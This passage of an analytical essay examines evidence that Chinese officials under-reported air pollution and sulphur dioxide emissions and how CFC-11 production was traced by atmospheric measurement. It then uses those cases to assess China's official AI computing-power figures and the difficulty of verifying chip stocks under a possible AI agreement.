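| Tianjin | 2001 | 26 / 19 | 2002 | 28 / 1 |
| Beijing | 2001 | 12 / 12 | 2007 | 57 / 5 |

All 48 of Xi'an's borderline days in 2007 fell below the line. If each day had independently had an even chance of falling on either side, the odds of that would have been about one in 280 trillion. Smog lingers, so the days were not really independent, but the weather can't explain a result this lopsided. That year Beijing's individual stations reported an index of exactly 100 on 191 occasions and never reported 101. When asked whether the city was manipulating its count, Du Shaozhong, the deputy head of its environmental bureau, pointed to "the most advanced scientific equipment in the world". The equipment may well have been excellent, but local officials handled its readings before anyone else saw them.

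According to Andrews, Beijing also replaced two monitoring stations in heavy traffic with three away from traffic in 2006. The traffic stations had recorded twice as much nitrogen oxide as the others, so the change alone could account for the whole reported fall in nitrogen dioxide since 1998. When he recalculated the city's index from the original stations, the cluster of days just below 100 disappeared. Du denied that the bureau had stopped using its two most polluted stations, according to Dialogue Earth's *Battle of the blue skies*, and Andrews answered with documents from official archives.

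In 2000 the central government also loosened the standard by doubling the permitted yearly average for nitrogen dioxide, and by 2005 no monitored city exceeded the new limit. Beijing's nine years of reported improvement therefore had at least three possible causes besides cleaner air, and only the clustering suggests that someone recorded a false number.

Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, tested for clustering more formally. They obtained confidential daily concentrations for 113 cities from 2001 to 2010, which spared them a problem with the public index. For sulphur dioxide the index changes scale at 100, so even honest readings would produce a jump there. For each city they estimated how common concentrations were immediately on either side of the blue sky line and calculated

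jump = ln(frequency just above) − ln(frequency just below).

The jump should be close to zero if officials report honestly, and negative if they move days from above the line to below it. It was significantly negative for PM10 in 61 cities, or 55% of those tested, when chance alone would have produced five or six. Beijing, Tianjin and Chongqing were among them, but Shanghai was not. The other two pollutants, which seldom kept a city from recording a blue sky day, showed no such pattern. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* also found a break at the line, using the published index for 37 large cities.

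Honest officials could cause some clustering by shutting factories when the index approached 100. Ghanem and Zhang accepted this but argued that it would produce a smooth bump in the distribution of readings rather than a sharp drop at 100, because nobody can control a whole city's air to within a microgram. They also matched pairs of similar cities and found that suspicious reports were more common on days with good visibility and little wind, when clear skies make a false report harder to spot.

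The test could not detect a city that subtracted the same amount from every reading, because this lowers every figure without creating a break. Ghanem and Zhang thought such manipulation unlikely. If they were right, the damage was modest. *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) estimates that officials in Beijing manipulated between 4% and 16.8% of reported blue sky days, depending on the year. For the 246 blue sky days Beijing reported in 2007, that would be 10 to 41 days.

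### When the readings went straight to Beijing

The central government then changed the reporting system, which exposed much more than borderline cheating. Public pressure had been growing since 2008, when the US embassy in Beijing began posting hourly readings of PM2.5, a finer dust that China did not yet report. Under the old system, nobody validated the data that local bureaus sent in, so a bureau could leave out the dirtiest hours or write a lower number. Under the new one, stations sent hourly readings to the environment ministry and the public at the same time, and software raised an alert if readings from neighbouring stations didn't match.

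The ministry ordered 74 cities to switch by 1 January 2013, another 116 by 1 January 2014 and the remaining 177 by that November. For PM10, the switch changed only how readings got from the instrument to the published figure, while the equipment and the method of measurement stayed the same.

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020) collected the exact date of the switch for 654 stations in 123 cities that had daily data from before and after it (*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*). A new data connection doesn't make the air dirtier, so a jump in reported pollution on that date most likely means the earlier reports were too low. Reported PM10 rose by 35 micrograms per cubic meter, or 35% of the average level after the switch.

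The economists checked several innocent explanations for the jump. A satellite measure of how much sunlight airborne particles block showed no change at the switch, and neither did the monitors at the US embassy and consulates in five Chinese cities. The weather did not change abruptly either. The new system required 20 hours of readings for a daily average instead of 12, but that change did not cause the jump.

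They also had to separate the effect of the switch from that of the season. Many cities switched on 1 January, in the middle of winter, when Chinese air is at its dirtiest. Here the staggered rollout helped, because some cities went through the same winter under the old system. The comparison is

earlier under-reporting = rise in cities that switched − rise in cities that had not yet switched.

Suppose one city's reported PM10 rises from 90 to 140 micrograms per cubic meter after the switch, while a nearby city still on the old system goes from 90 to 105. Winter explains about 15 micrograms of the first city's rise, and the other 35 or so is pollution that officials had been hiding. The second city may be underreporting too, but its rise still measures the effect of winter as long as it keeps underreporting by the same amount.

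Greenstone and colleagues studied cities that switched to automatic monitoring on 1 January 2013 and cities that switched a year later. Reported PM10 was 24 to 32% higher after the switch, and the difference lasted through the year. The increase was larger, at 57 micrograms per cubic metre, in cities that waited for their deadline. This suggests that the increase didn't come from officials picking a convenient date, which was possible because half the first group switched early. The economists also used satellite and weather data to estimate what the pre-switch readings should have been, and their estimates averaged 29% above what the cities had reported.

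These results suggest that many cities had lowered their figures across the board and not only near the cutoff, which Ghanem and Zhang had considered unlikely. Under-reporting also followed incentives closely. Reported PM10, which determined the published index more than 90% of the time, jumped by about a third after the switch, while nitrogen dioxide rose by 6% and sulphur dioxide showed no clear change. The clustering below 100 disappeared and monthly PM10 readings became about 42% more variable, so the old figures had been too smooth as well as too low.

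Cheating was not detectable in every city. Greenstone and colleagues estimated the jump separately for 74 cities and found it significantly positive in 33 and above 75 micrograms in 12. The largest jumps tended to be in poorer cities and cities whose air was actually dirtier, which fits the idea that officials cheated where honest figures would have hurt them most. Ghanem and Zhang, however, had found stronger signs of manipulation in richer cities. Their test measures the strength of the evidence for a break at the line, not how many micrograms officials hid, so the two findings may describe different behavior.

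The switch worked because the officials being judged on pollution no longer reported it themselves. The central government owned the new system and wanted accurate data from lower levels of government. The system would have done much less to stop a central government from misleading others, because the ministry received and published the data.

### Cotton in the pipes

Once officials could no longer edit the readings, some interfered with the air reaching the instruments. Police arrested five environmental protection officials in Xi'an in October 2016. According to Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017), the officials had stuffed cotton yarn into the pipes of air quality detectors, among other acts of sabotage. That December, China's top court and prosecutor's office made tampering with pollution monitors a crime.

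The instrument could work correctly while the sample was false, as with the diluted wastewater in Guangdong. Xi'an was also the city with 48 borderline days in 2007 and none above the cutoff. The pressure to report clean air had apparently continued after the old reporting system ended.

Cases like this imply that the 35% jump underestimates earlier cheating, because it wouldn't include any cheating that continued after the switch. They don't show how common tampering was. Regulators told Greenstone and colleagues that the typical methods had been selective reporting and false numbers, and the economists thought tricks such as spraying water in front of a monitor might be less common.

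Local officials have a harder time distorting readings in this way when they cannot touch the instrument. Respiratory Therapy's *Local monitoring stations under-report air pollution in China* describes a comparison that found statistically significant differences between local government stations and the monitors at the US embassy and consulates in five cities. However, each American monitor measured the air at only one address, and a city's average can differ from that reading even if nobody misreports it.

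### Chimneys and satellites

Satellite readings, which power plants can't tamper with, offer a similar test of the plants' reported emissions. From the end of 2013, more than 14,000 Chinese firms had to post hourly readings from their smokestack monitors online. From 1 July 2014, existing coal plants also had to meet stricter limits on sulphur dioxide. The limit fell from 400 milligrams per cubic metre of exhaust gas to 200 in most of the country and 50 in "key regions", mainly the crowded areas around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou.

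Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared the smokestack readings with sulphur dioxide data from a NASA satellite instrument. The smokestack readings were hourly and covered 256 plants in four provinces. Because the satellite can't isolate a single chimney, they averaged its readings over a circle of 35 kilometres around each plant. They kept only the 35 plants that each had at least half the power capacity in their circle. For these plants, they estimated the change at the deadline, allowing for the season, the weather and differences between plants in each year.

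| | Other regions | Key regions |
|---|---|---|
| New limit (milligrams per cubic metre) | 200 | 50 |
| Change in smokestack readings (log points) | −32.5 | −50.9 |
| Change in satellite readings (log points) | −20.8 | +0.4 |

The fall of 50.9 log points is a drop of about 40%, because a log point is close to 1% only for small changes. In the regions with the easier limit, the satellite data confirmed much of the reported reduction, but could not be expected to confirm all of it because other sources inside the circle had not cut their emissions. When Karplus and colleagues kept only plants with at least 70% of local capacity, the two falls in those regions were almost equal, at 26.8 and 27.0.

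Plants in the key regions reported the deepest cuts, but the satellite detected none there. Falsification would explain this, and the monitors' records provide some evidence for it. Plants sometimes stopped reporting for a few weeks, saying their pollution controls had broken down. After these gaps, reported compliance improved substantially in key regions but hardly changed elsewhere. Penalties for false data had also historically been lower than those for exceeding the limit.

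Another possible explanation from Karplus and colleagues is that a plant ran its monitored boilers less and its dirtier, unmonitored boilers more. Every figure the plant posted would then be correct, but the figures would omit emissions from the unmonitored boilers. The researchers also considered whether neighbouring factories had increased their emissions and cancelled out the plants' reductions, but the factories' own monitors showed no such increase.

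The evidence for the key regions is thinner than it looks in the table, with only 190 monthly observations, probably from fewer than ten plants. The two satellite estimates differ by about 21 points, and their standard errors imply a margin of error of roughly 24 points on that difference. The satellite's raw averages also fell by 19% in the key regions after the deadline, slightly more than elsewhere. This before-and-after comparison is not fair because the earlier period had proportionally more winter months, but it does mean that the finding is about a missing drop at the deadline, not a failure to clean the air over the whole period.

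Plants in the key regions did not all pretend to comply, since their own monitors showed emissions above the new limit about half the time after July 2014. Karplus and colleagues concluded that manipulation there was plausible but far from universal, and that it may have grown as compliance became more expensive. Similarly, misreporting in the cities was worst where officials had the most to lose from honest figures.

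### The banned gas

CFC-11 is a chlorofluorocarbon, a gas that damages the ozone layer, and manufacturers once used it widely to make insulating foam. Countries agreed to phase it out under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, and emissions fell for decades before unexpectedly rising from 2013.

Scientists can calculate the world's emissions without asking any country, because the gas mixes through the whole atmosphere and breaks down at a known, slow rate:

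emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed.

Suppose the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes of a gas and sunlight destroys 2% of it, or 100,000 tonnes, in a year. If the total falls by only 35,000 tonnes that year, someone must have released 65,000. This arithmetic shows that emissions have risen but not where.

In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) used stations that measure the air continuously to find the source. Measurements in Europe, North America and Australia were consistent with declining emissions there. At Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, concentrations spiked whenever polluted air blew over, and these spikes grew after 2012, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. The researchers then used weather data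 to simulate how plumes travel, as they explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. They matched the simulations to the measurements to estimate which areas the gas had come from.

The researchers traced the increase mainly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei and the area around them. Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which was 40 to 60% of the global rise. That estimate implies a global rise of between 12,000 and 17,500 tonnes a year, so the sources of at least 40% of it remained unknown. Some of the missing gas may have come from regions that no station covered. An article on the findings in The Conversation (2019) called for more stations, partly so that scientists could identify future violations faster.

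Old foam and refrigerators still leak CFC-11, so an increase in emissions does not by itself prove that anyone has broken the ban. But the researchers judged that the gas probably came from new production, which Nature Asia describes as unreported, though they could not tell which industry was responsible. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, and the *New York Times* had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using the gas, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*. The atmospheric measurements showed how much gas was being emitted and where, more convincingly than interviews with factory owners could have.

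By the time the study appeared in May 2019, Chinese authorities had found and closed some illegal production plants. The closures alone would have been weak evidence that the problem was solved, because some coal mines had closed only on paper. In *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, Park and colleagues (2021) used measurements from the two stations that had detected the problem to check whether it had ended. They estimated emissions of about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, back to the level before 2013.

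None of this shows whether China's central government knew about the illegal production. A government can submit the same declaration, and instruments can record the same pollution, whether it is concealing a violation or has not noticed it. Independent measurement can also help a government that has fixed the problem, since its rivals do not have to take its word.

However, researchers located the main source of the rise only in 2019, about six years after it began, when production was already falling. That delay was tolerable for a gas that does its damage over decades, but under an agreement on AI, a state could buy its chips, train a model and finish using it in less than six years.

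### What AI chips lack

AI chips release nothing comparable to CFC-11. That gas spread beyond China's borders, and a station in South Korea could identify it because its chemistry is distinctive and almost nobody was supposed to be making it. A working chip gives off only heat, as every other machine does, and a chip in storage doesn't give off any. Satellites can detect a large data centre or the power lines that feed it, but not what the chips are computing. Karplus and colleagues had trouble isolating individual chimneys in satellite data, and only 16% of the plants they studied stood far enough from other large plants for a fair comparison. A data centre that mixes AI chips with ordinary servers, or stands inside an industrial zone, would be at least as hard to isolate.

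NASA could measure sulphur dioxide from orbit, and the American embassy could measure the polluted air that reached its monitor, without China's permission. Devices outside the declaring state's control could also count chips or record their use, but outsiders would normally need the state's consent to place them on the chips or at the sites. The Xi'an case also shows that such a device has to be secure at the point where it takes its measurement, as well as in how it sends the result.

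Before-and-after comparisons are also weaker for chips. Greenstone and colleagues could interpret a jump in reported pollution because a city can't change its air on the day the new system starts. But a state that knows an inspection date can move chips out of a building beforehand, so inspectors would find what it had declared and no jump would appear. Staggered inspections might reveal misreporting if a state could not move chips fast enough, or if declared use rose at each site as soon as monitoring began, but a state that knew the schedule could prepare for both.

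Clustering just below a limit would also be much weaker evidence of false reporting in compute data than in PM10 readings. It was suspicious in PM10 readings because nobody can control a city's air pollution that precisely. A developer can set the size of a training run in advance, so if an agreement capped runs at 10^25 operations, honest companies might well plan many runs to finish just under the cap.

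## China's official figures for AI computing power

No satellite or air sampler can count AI chips, so the obvious starting point is China's own figures. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) publishes a national figure every few months, and the National Data Administration (NDA) publishes one in its annual report. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, makes its own estimates. For 2023, CAICT's total was almost twice MIIT's, although both used the same number format.

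### Servers sold and servers installed

CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021) explains how the institute gets its number. It assumes that a server lasts six years, so the servers in existence are roughly those sold in the last six years. In the current version, the formula for AI is

AI computing power = sum over six years of (AI servers shipped that year × average speed of an AI server that year).

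CAICT does the same for ordinary servers, adds an estimate for supercomputers and converts everything to FP32. It leaves out personal computers and phones. Its yearly "blue book" on computing power, *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书* (2025), gives the 2023 figures as 289.4 EFLOPS for AI servers, 140.4 for ordinary servers and 5.1 for supercomputers, a total of 435. Manufacturers had shipped about 1.14 million AI servers in China over the six years, so CAICT must have assumed an average of about 250 TFLOPS per server.

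The total is therefore an estimate, which CAICT can calculate without knowing where the servers are or whether they are switched on. It includes the full capacity of new servers that haven't been unpacked and leaves out seven-year-old servers that are still in constant use. It also depends heavily on the average speed, since an "AI server" may hold one modest chip or eight fast ones.

The method is even weaker at showing where the equipment is. CAICT credits the eastern provinces with 91% of the country's computing equipment, and attributes Beijing's large lead to purchases by the internet companies, banks and technology firms based there. Such firms often run servers in places with cheaper electricity, such as Inner Mongolia, so the provincial figures seem to show who bought the servers more than where the servers are.

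The ministry starts from facilities instead: data centres, AI computing centres and supercomputing centres. Its total for the end of 2023 was 230 EFLOPS, also in FP32. Servers that companies keep on their own premises could explain the missing 205 EFLOPS, but another number in the blue book makes it hard to believe that they explain all of it. The NDA counted more than 25 million servers in use in data centres at the time, whereas CAICT's six years of shipments add up to only about 23 million. If data centres held more servers than CAICT counted in total, their computing power should not have been lower than CAICT's figure.

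The two figures are consistent if the data centres held nearly all the ordinary servers, including some older than six years, but reported much less AI capacity than CAICT estimated. Subtracting CAICT's figures for ordinary servers and supercomputers from the ministry's 230 leaves about 85 EFLOPS for AI, less than a third of CAICT's 289. This is only an inference, but CAICT seems to have had trouble with the facility data too. That year it dropped facility-based computing power from its index of provinces, citing the availability of data and how representative the measure was.

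Whether China met a target can depend on which total is used. According to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), a national programme aimed to reach 300 EFLOPS in FP32 in 2025. At the end of 2023, China was still 70 EFLOPS short by the ministry's count but had already exceeded the target by 135 EFLOPS by CAICT's.

### The change to FP16

FP32 used to be the official standard for measuring a data centre's computing power, and is specified in an official glossary of data-centre terms on the Beijing city government's website. In August 2025, a vice-minister at MIIT announced that China had 788 EFLOPS of intelligent computing power at the end of June, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025), a report on that year's national computing conference. The report doesn't give the number format. AI processors alone were now supposedly more than three times as fast as all Chinese data centres had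 been 18 months earlier.

The 788 EFLOPS figure can't be in FP32. An H100 reaches about 67 TFLOPS in FP32, so that total would require nearly 12 million H100s. The ChinaTalk newsletter's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites an estimate that the world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, and calculates that China had access to about an eighth of that. In FP16, an H100 reaches about 1,000 TFLOPS, so 788 EFLOPS would equal about 790,000 H100s, which is believable.

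The ministry therefore changed format between the end of 2023 and the middle of 2025. It had probably done so by March 2025, when it reported 748 EFLOPS of intelligent computing power, supposedly 35% of the country's total. If both numbers were in the same format, non-AI computing would have totaled almost 1,400 EFLOPS, nearly ten times CAICT's estimate for 2023. More likely, the share was in FP32 and the amount in FP16.

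The ministry's figure for AI capacity seems to have risen ninefold over those 18 months, from about 85 EFLOPS to 788, but most of that apparent growth came from the change of unit from FP32 to FP16. An H100 is 15 times as fast in FP16 as in FP32, and for many other chips the ratio is lower. If the average ratio for China's chips was 8, the 788 EFLOPS were about 98 in FP32, and capacity had grown by only about 15%. If the average was 15, they were about 53 in FP32, and capacity had shrunk. A fall is hard to believe when Chinese companies were rushing to buy AI servers, so the average ratio was probably well below 15. Calculating the true growth rate would require knowing the mix of chips.

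The same thing could happen again, because AI developers are now moving to 8-bit numbers. An engineer at the Chinese chip start-up Moore Threads explains in the Henan government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025) that the 8-bit format, FP8, doubles computing efficiency. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had just announced a version of FP8 tailored to the next generation of domestic chips. If the ministry began to rate chips in FP8, the national total could roughly double even if no chips were added.

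### Five totals in fifteen months

MIIT's figure for the end of March 2026 comes from Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026), and its June figure comes from Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). Global Times (2026) reports the NDA's figure for the end of 2025. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa (2026) reported the latest number from a computing conference in Hunan.

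The last column of the table shows estimates by IDC, an American market research firm, and Inspur, a Chinese company that sells AI servers and so benefits from demand for them.

| Date | Official figure (EFLOPS) | Issued by | Format | IDC–Inspur, same year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 230 (all computing) | MIIT | FP32 | 417 (implied) |
| End of 2023 | 289 (AI only) | CAICT | FP32 | 417 (implied) |
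| June 2025 | 788 | MIIT | Not stated, apparently FP16 | 1,037, later 1,371 (implied) |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | NDA | Not stated, apparently FP16 | 1,037, later 1,371 (implied) |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | MIIT | Not stated, apparently FP16 | 2,577 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | MIIT | Not stated, apparently FP16 | 2,577 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | Given at a conference | Not stated, apparently FP16 | 2,577 |

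The official series has a strange jump at the end of 2025. The September 2026 figure was 146% higher than a year before, which puts September 2025 at about 1,054 EFLOPS. That would mean capacity grew by 34% in the third quarter of 2025 and 51% in the fourth, then by 16 to 19% in each quarter of 2026.

The table also switches from MIIT's figures to the NDA's in the fourth quarter of 2025. Without the NDA's number, and assuming steady growth from September to March, the total for the end of 2025 would be about 1,410 EFLOPS. The NDA's figure is 13% higher. Construction may have sped up that winter, but the NDA may also include more facilities. The number of standard racks, the cabinets that hold servers, also grew faster when the source changed. MIIT reported 10.85 million in June 2025, up 34% in the 18 months since the end of 2023. Six months later the NDA reported 13.73 million, up another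 27%.

Commercial estimates have had to rise towards the official figures. In early 2025, IDC and Inspur put China's AI capacity for 2024 at 725.3 EFLOPS (Gu, 2025), and IDC (2025) forecast a 43% rise to 1,037.3 EFLOPS for 2025. The NDA's eventual figure for 2025 was 53% above that forecast. According to Global Times, the 2026 edition forecasts 2,576.5 EFLOPS for 2026, up 87.9%, so IDC and Inspur must have raised their own 2025 figure to about 1,371 EFLOPS.

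CAICT names IDC as one of its sources, so these estimates are not an independent check on its figures. Even so, the figures for 2023 differ. If IDC and Inspur used FP32, as CAICT did, their figure of 417 is 44% higher than CAICT's 289. If they used FP16, their figure should be several times as large as CAICT's, not just 44% higher.

### What the monitoring platforms cover

The government is also trying to monitor computing facilities directly. The NDA's annual report, as relayed by Global Times, describes a national platform that monitors 1,129 computing facilities and can schedule 110 EFLOPS, meaning it can send users' jobs to whichever centre has room. That is 7% of the 1,590 EFLOPS that the NDA reported for the end of 2025. The platform may well monitor much more capacity than it can schedule, but the article doesn't give the combined capacity of the 1,129 facilities, so 7% is only a lower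 limit on the share of capacity the NDA can monitor.

MIIT has been building its own monitoring platform. By August 2025 it had connected ten provincial branches, but not those in Beijing or Guangdong, the two leaders in CAICT's index. A year later the ministry announced that it had achieved "integrated, coordinated monitoring of computing power nationwide", according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). The platform is just a faster survey if operators type in their own numbers, but if software reads the numbers from the machines, it is closer to the air-quality system that caught local officials out after 2013.

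CAICT's chief engineer, He Baohong, said at the same conference that policy attention had moved from building facilities to whether their resources can be "perceived, scheduled and ultimately used". That suggests the central government did not yet have clear information about the facilities it was counting.

### Conversion to H100-equivalents

To compare the official total with outside estimates, we need to express it in chips:

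H100-equivalents = total speed in FP16 ÷ speed of one H100 in FP16.

For June 2026, that is 2,185 × 10^18 divided by about 10^15, or roughly 2.2 million. The same division gives 1.6 million for the end of 2025 and 2.6 million for September 2026.

The largest possible error comes from how operators rate their chips. For recent chips, Nvidia publishes a "dense" speed for ordinary calculations and a "sparse" speed that is twice as high. The sparse speed applies only if half the numbers in the model are zeros in a set pattern, so that the chip can skip them. Developers rarely arrange their models this way, but Nvidia prints the higher number on the data sheet. Companies report TFLOPS on the NDA's survey forms, which don't specify a number format or which of the two speeds to use, so a company could enter either speed in good faith.

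Some capacity may also be counted twice. When one company owns a building and another owns the servers in it, both may report the servers. A centrally owned group's data centre could also appear in both the group's return and the province's.

Retired chips are unlikely to inflate the total much, because most of the stock is new. Chips installed by June 2025 account for at most 788 of the 2,185 EFLOPS. If a tenth of them have since failed and their owners still report them, the total is less than 4% too high.

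| Assumption about the 2,185 EFLOPS | H100-equivalents (millions) |
|---|---|
| Dense FP16 ratings, every chip working and counted once | 2.2 |
| A tenth of the chips from before July 2025 no longer work | 2.1 |
| One chip in ten counted twice | 2.0 |
| Half of the total uses sparse ratings | 1.6 |
| All of the total uses sparse ratings | 1.1 |

These corrections all lower the number, but counting unreported chips would raise it. Large firms outside the computing sector that run their own data centres have no line for computing power on the NDA's form, and companies with smuggled chips may choose not to report them.

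### Independent counts of the chips

ChinaTalk published the most complete outside count in 2026. Its analyst, Aqib Zakaria, added up legal imports, smuggled chips, chips made in China and chips abroad that Chinese companies rent over the internet. He relied on estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, for legal imports, and mostly on figures traceable to company reports for domestic chips. For smuggled and rented chips, he ran simulations that drew each uncertain quantity at random many thousands of times to see how far the total could vary.

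| Source of chips | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Used remotely, outside China | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

The total is about 2.8 million. A second ChinaTalk article, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, reached the same number by estimating how much computing China's AI companies need. Its author, Nick Corvino, acknowledges that his estimate involves much more guesswork, so the match may be partly luck.

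China's official total should cover only chips inside the country, which are in the first three rows. Those rows add up to about 1.8 million, against the NDA's 1.6 million for the end of 2025, which is close for two numbers with such different origins. The official figure does not seem to have influenced Zakaria, since his article doesn't mention it and a reader raised it in the comments.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the smuggled chips higher, at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and news investigations describe nearly 300,000 that disappeared from legal supply chains. About nine-tenths of these come from two cases, one involving employees of the American server maker Supermicro and the other a Singaporean cloud company, Megaspeed. To get from such cases to a total, Epoch in effect calculates

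smuggled chips = chips in known cases × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected.

If half of the 300,000 chips arrived and investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the total is 600,000. Epoch's central guess for the detection rate is about a quarter, with a range of 10 to 80%, but it is partly based on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch made a second estimate from the number of dealers inside China and how many chips each sells, then combined the two. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traced diverted Nvidia chips through six months of government records, also thinks its own count is almost certainly too low.

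A single news story can change estimates of chip smuggling substantially. Zakaria's estimate of the number of chips smuggled in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro case became public.

According to Epoch, 660,000 smuggled chips would be about a third of China's stock, which implies a total of around 1.9 million. If the official figure for the end of 2025 is supposed to include smuggled chips, it is 12 to 15% below both outside estimates. If owners left those chips out, the figure should be compared with the 1.2 to 1.4 million chips that China bought legally or made itself, and it is about 15 to 30% too high. We can't tell which way the official figure is wrong without knowing whether it includes smuggled chips.

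Chinese customs officers do seem to record some smuggled AI chips. Epoch AI reports on its *Geopolitics of AI* page that China registered $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia registered only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The Chinese figures were probably more complete. American rules restrict the export of these chips, but selling them inside China is legal, so importers had less to hide from Chinese customs than exporters had to hide in Malaysia. Similarly, Chinese mines and provinces left coal out of their reports when their own government was restricting it.

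The agreement is weaker for growth than for the total. In the year to June 2026, the official series added about 1,400 EFLOPS, or 1.4 million H100-equivalents, which is more than three-quarters of all the computing power ChinaTalk could find in China from previous years. Chinese factories are unlikely to have supplied most of that increase. Huawei, the largest Chinese maker, can't get enough of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100.

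Legal imports or smuggling may have filled the gap. ChinaTalk noted that Chinese orders for the H200 were awaiting approval when it made its count. But officials could also have found facilities they had missed before, or operators could have started using more generous ratings. With GDP and coal, omitting a steady share made the level wrong but left the growth rate about right. For computing power, the level looks reasonable but the growth rate is harder to believe, as one would expect if each survey covered more of the country than the last.

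The official and outside figures are much further apart on China's share of the world's AI compute. CAICT put it at 33% for 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives Chinese companies just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, and its later analysis of customs records puts about 10% of the compute added since 2022 in China. Part of the difference is real, because China's share has fallen as American companies have bought more. CAICT also counts chips up to six years old and rates them in FP32, which favors older chips more than FP16 does. China's official total in June 2026 was 2.2 million H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies AI chips to Google, shipped 2 million in the third quarter of that year alone.

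Outsiders can also estimate the computing power of individual sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment, along with company disclosures, to estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 3% of the official total for September 2026. China had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each in June 2026, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). If each had just over 10,000 chips and used Huawei's older 910B, which is worth about a third of an H100, together they would hold only 8% of the total. Without a list of the sites, outsiders cannot tell how much of the rest is in data centres large enough to find by satellite. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) use Epoch's data on known Chinese clusters only as a lower limit, because coverage is thin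 and China publishes so little.

### The claim of 6,000 times more hidden compute

In April 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that China might have a "dark pool" of computing power thousands of times larger than its public reports suggest. The article, which The Star reprinted, put MIIT's figure of 1,882 EFLOPS at more than 6,000 times the total for China's machines on the Top500 list of supercomputers, so those machines must have totaled about 0.3 EFLOPS.

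The 1,882 EFLOPS figure is for FP16 arithmetic, while the Top500 test uses 64-bit arithmetic, which is far slower. According to the article, the figure would fall to between 120 and 230 EFLOPS by the Top500's standard. This conversion alone reduces the ratio from 6,000 to between 380 and 730.

The two figures also count different things, because most companies never enter their data centres in the Top500. By the same reasoning, the United States would have a dark pool too. The article cites estimates that the country holds 50 to 75% of the world's capacity, or 10 to 15 million H100-equivalents if the world has 20 million. In FP16, that is at least 5,500 times the speed of El Capitan, the fastest American machine on the list. Including the other American entries would lower the ratio, but it would still be very large.

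China has stopped entering its best supercomputers in the Top500, so some of its computing power is hidden, but CAICT's figures suggest that the missing amount is small. CAICT estimates that all Chinese supercomputers provided 5.1 EFLOPS in 2023, based on the Top500, a Chinese ranking and information from manufacturers. Even allowing for the less demanding FP32 format, that is several times what the Top500 shows, but less than 2% of CAICT's total for the country. A vice-minister announced the other 1,800-odd EFLOPS at a press conference. China does not disclose where the chips are or who owns them.

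The United States doesn't publish a national total. Private companies own most of its AI data centres and measure them in different ways, so any comparison with China's official figure has to use an outside estimate of the American total. China is more open in this narrow respect, though outsiders can work out a good deal from the sales figures that American chip companies publish.

### Idle chips and local ambitions

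In July 2026 MIIT said that the "overall utilization rate" of the country's computing facilities was 71.4%. The official glossary defines a data centre's utilisation as the number of racks in use divided by the total number of racks, so a rack counts as used even if its chips sit idle all day. If 71.4% of racks hold equipment and the chips in them work half the time, the facilities are running at about 36% of their capacity. Xinhua doesn't give the definition behind the new figure, so the ministry may have changed it. If the definition is the same, the rate has risen from just under 60% at the end of 2023.

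Other official sources acknowledge that many AI centres are underused. A CAICT report from November 2025 says that usage varies widely between centres and singles out those built by local governments or state investment companies. An article on the NBS website promotes Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, as a future "world computing valley", but says the city still needs to make better use of its computing power.

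Idle chips don't make the national total wrong, since it measures what chips could do at full speed, but they do suggest why some local governments built the centres. Shanxi province hosted the 2025 computing conference and used it to announce that it had 32 EFLOPS and ranked among the country's leaders. CAICT ranks the provinces every year, and calculates that each extra point on its index is associated with 122 billion yuan more GDP. This is only a correlation, because rich provinces buy more servers, but an ambitious governor may read it as cause and effect. Much the same incentives led county heads to inflate GDP, and a visiting inspector would find a data centre harder to judge than a factory.

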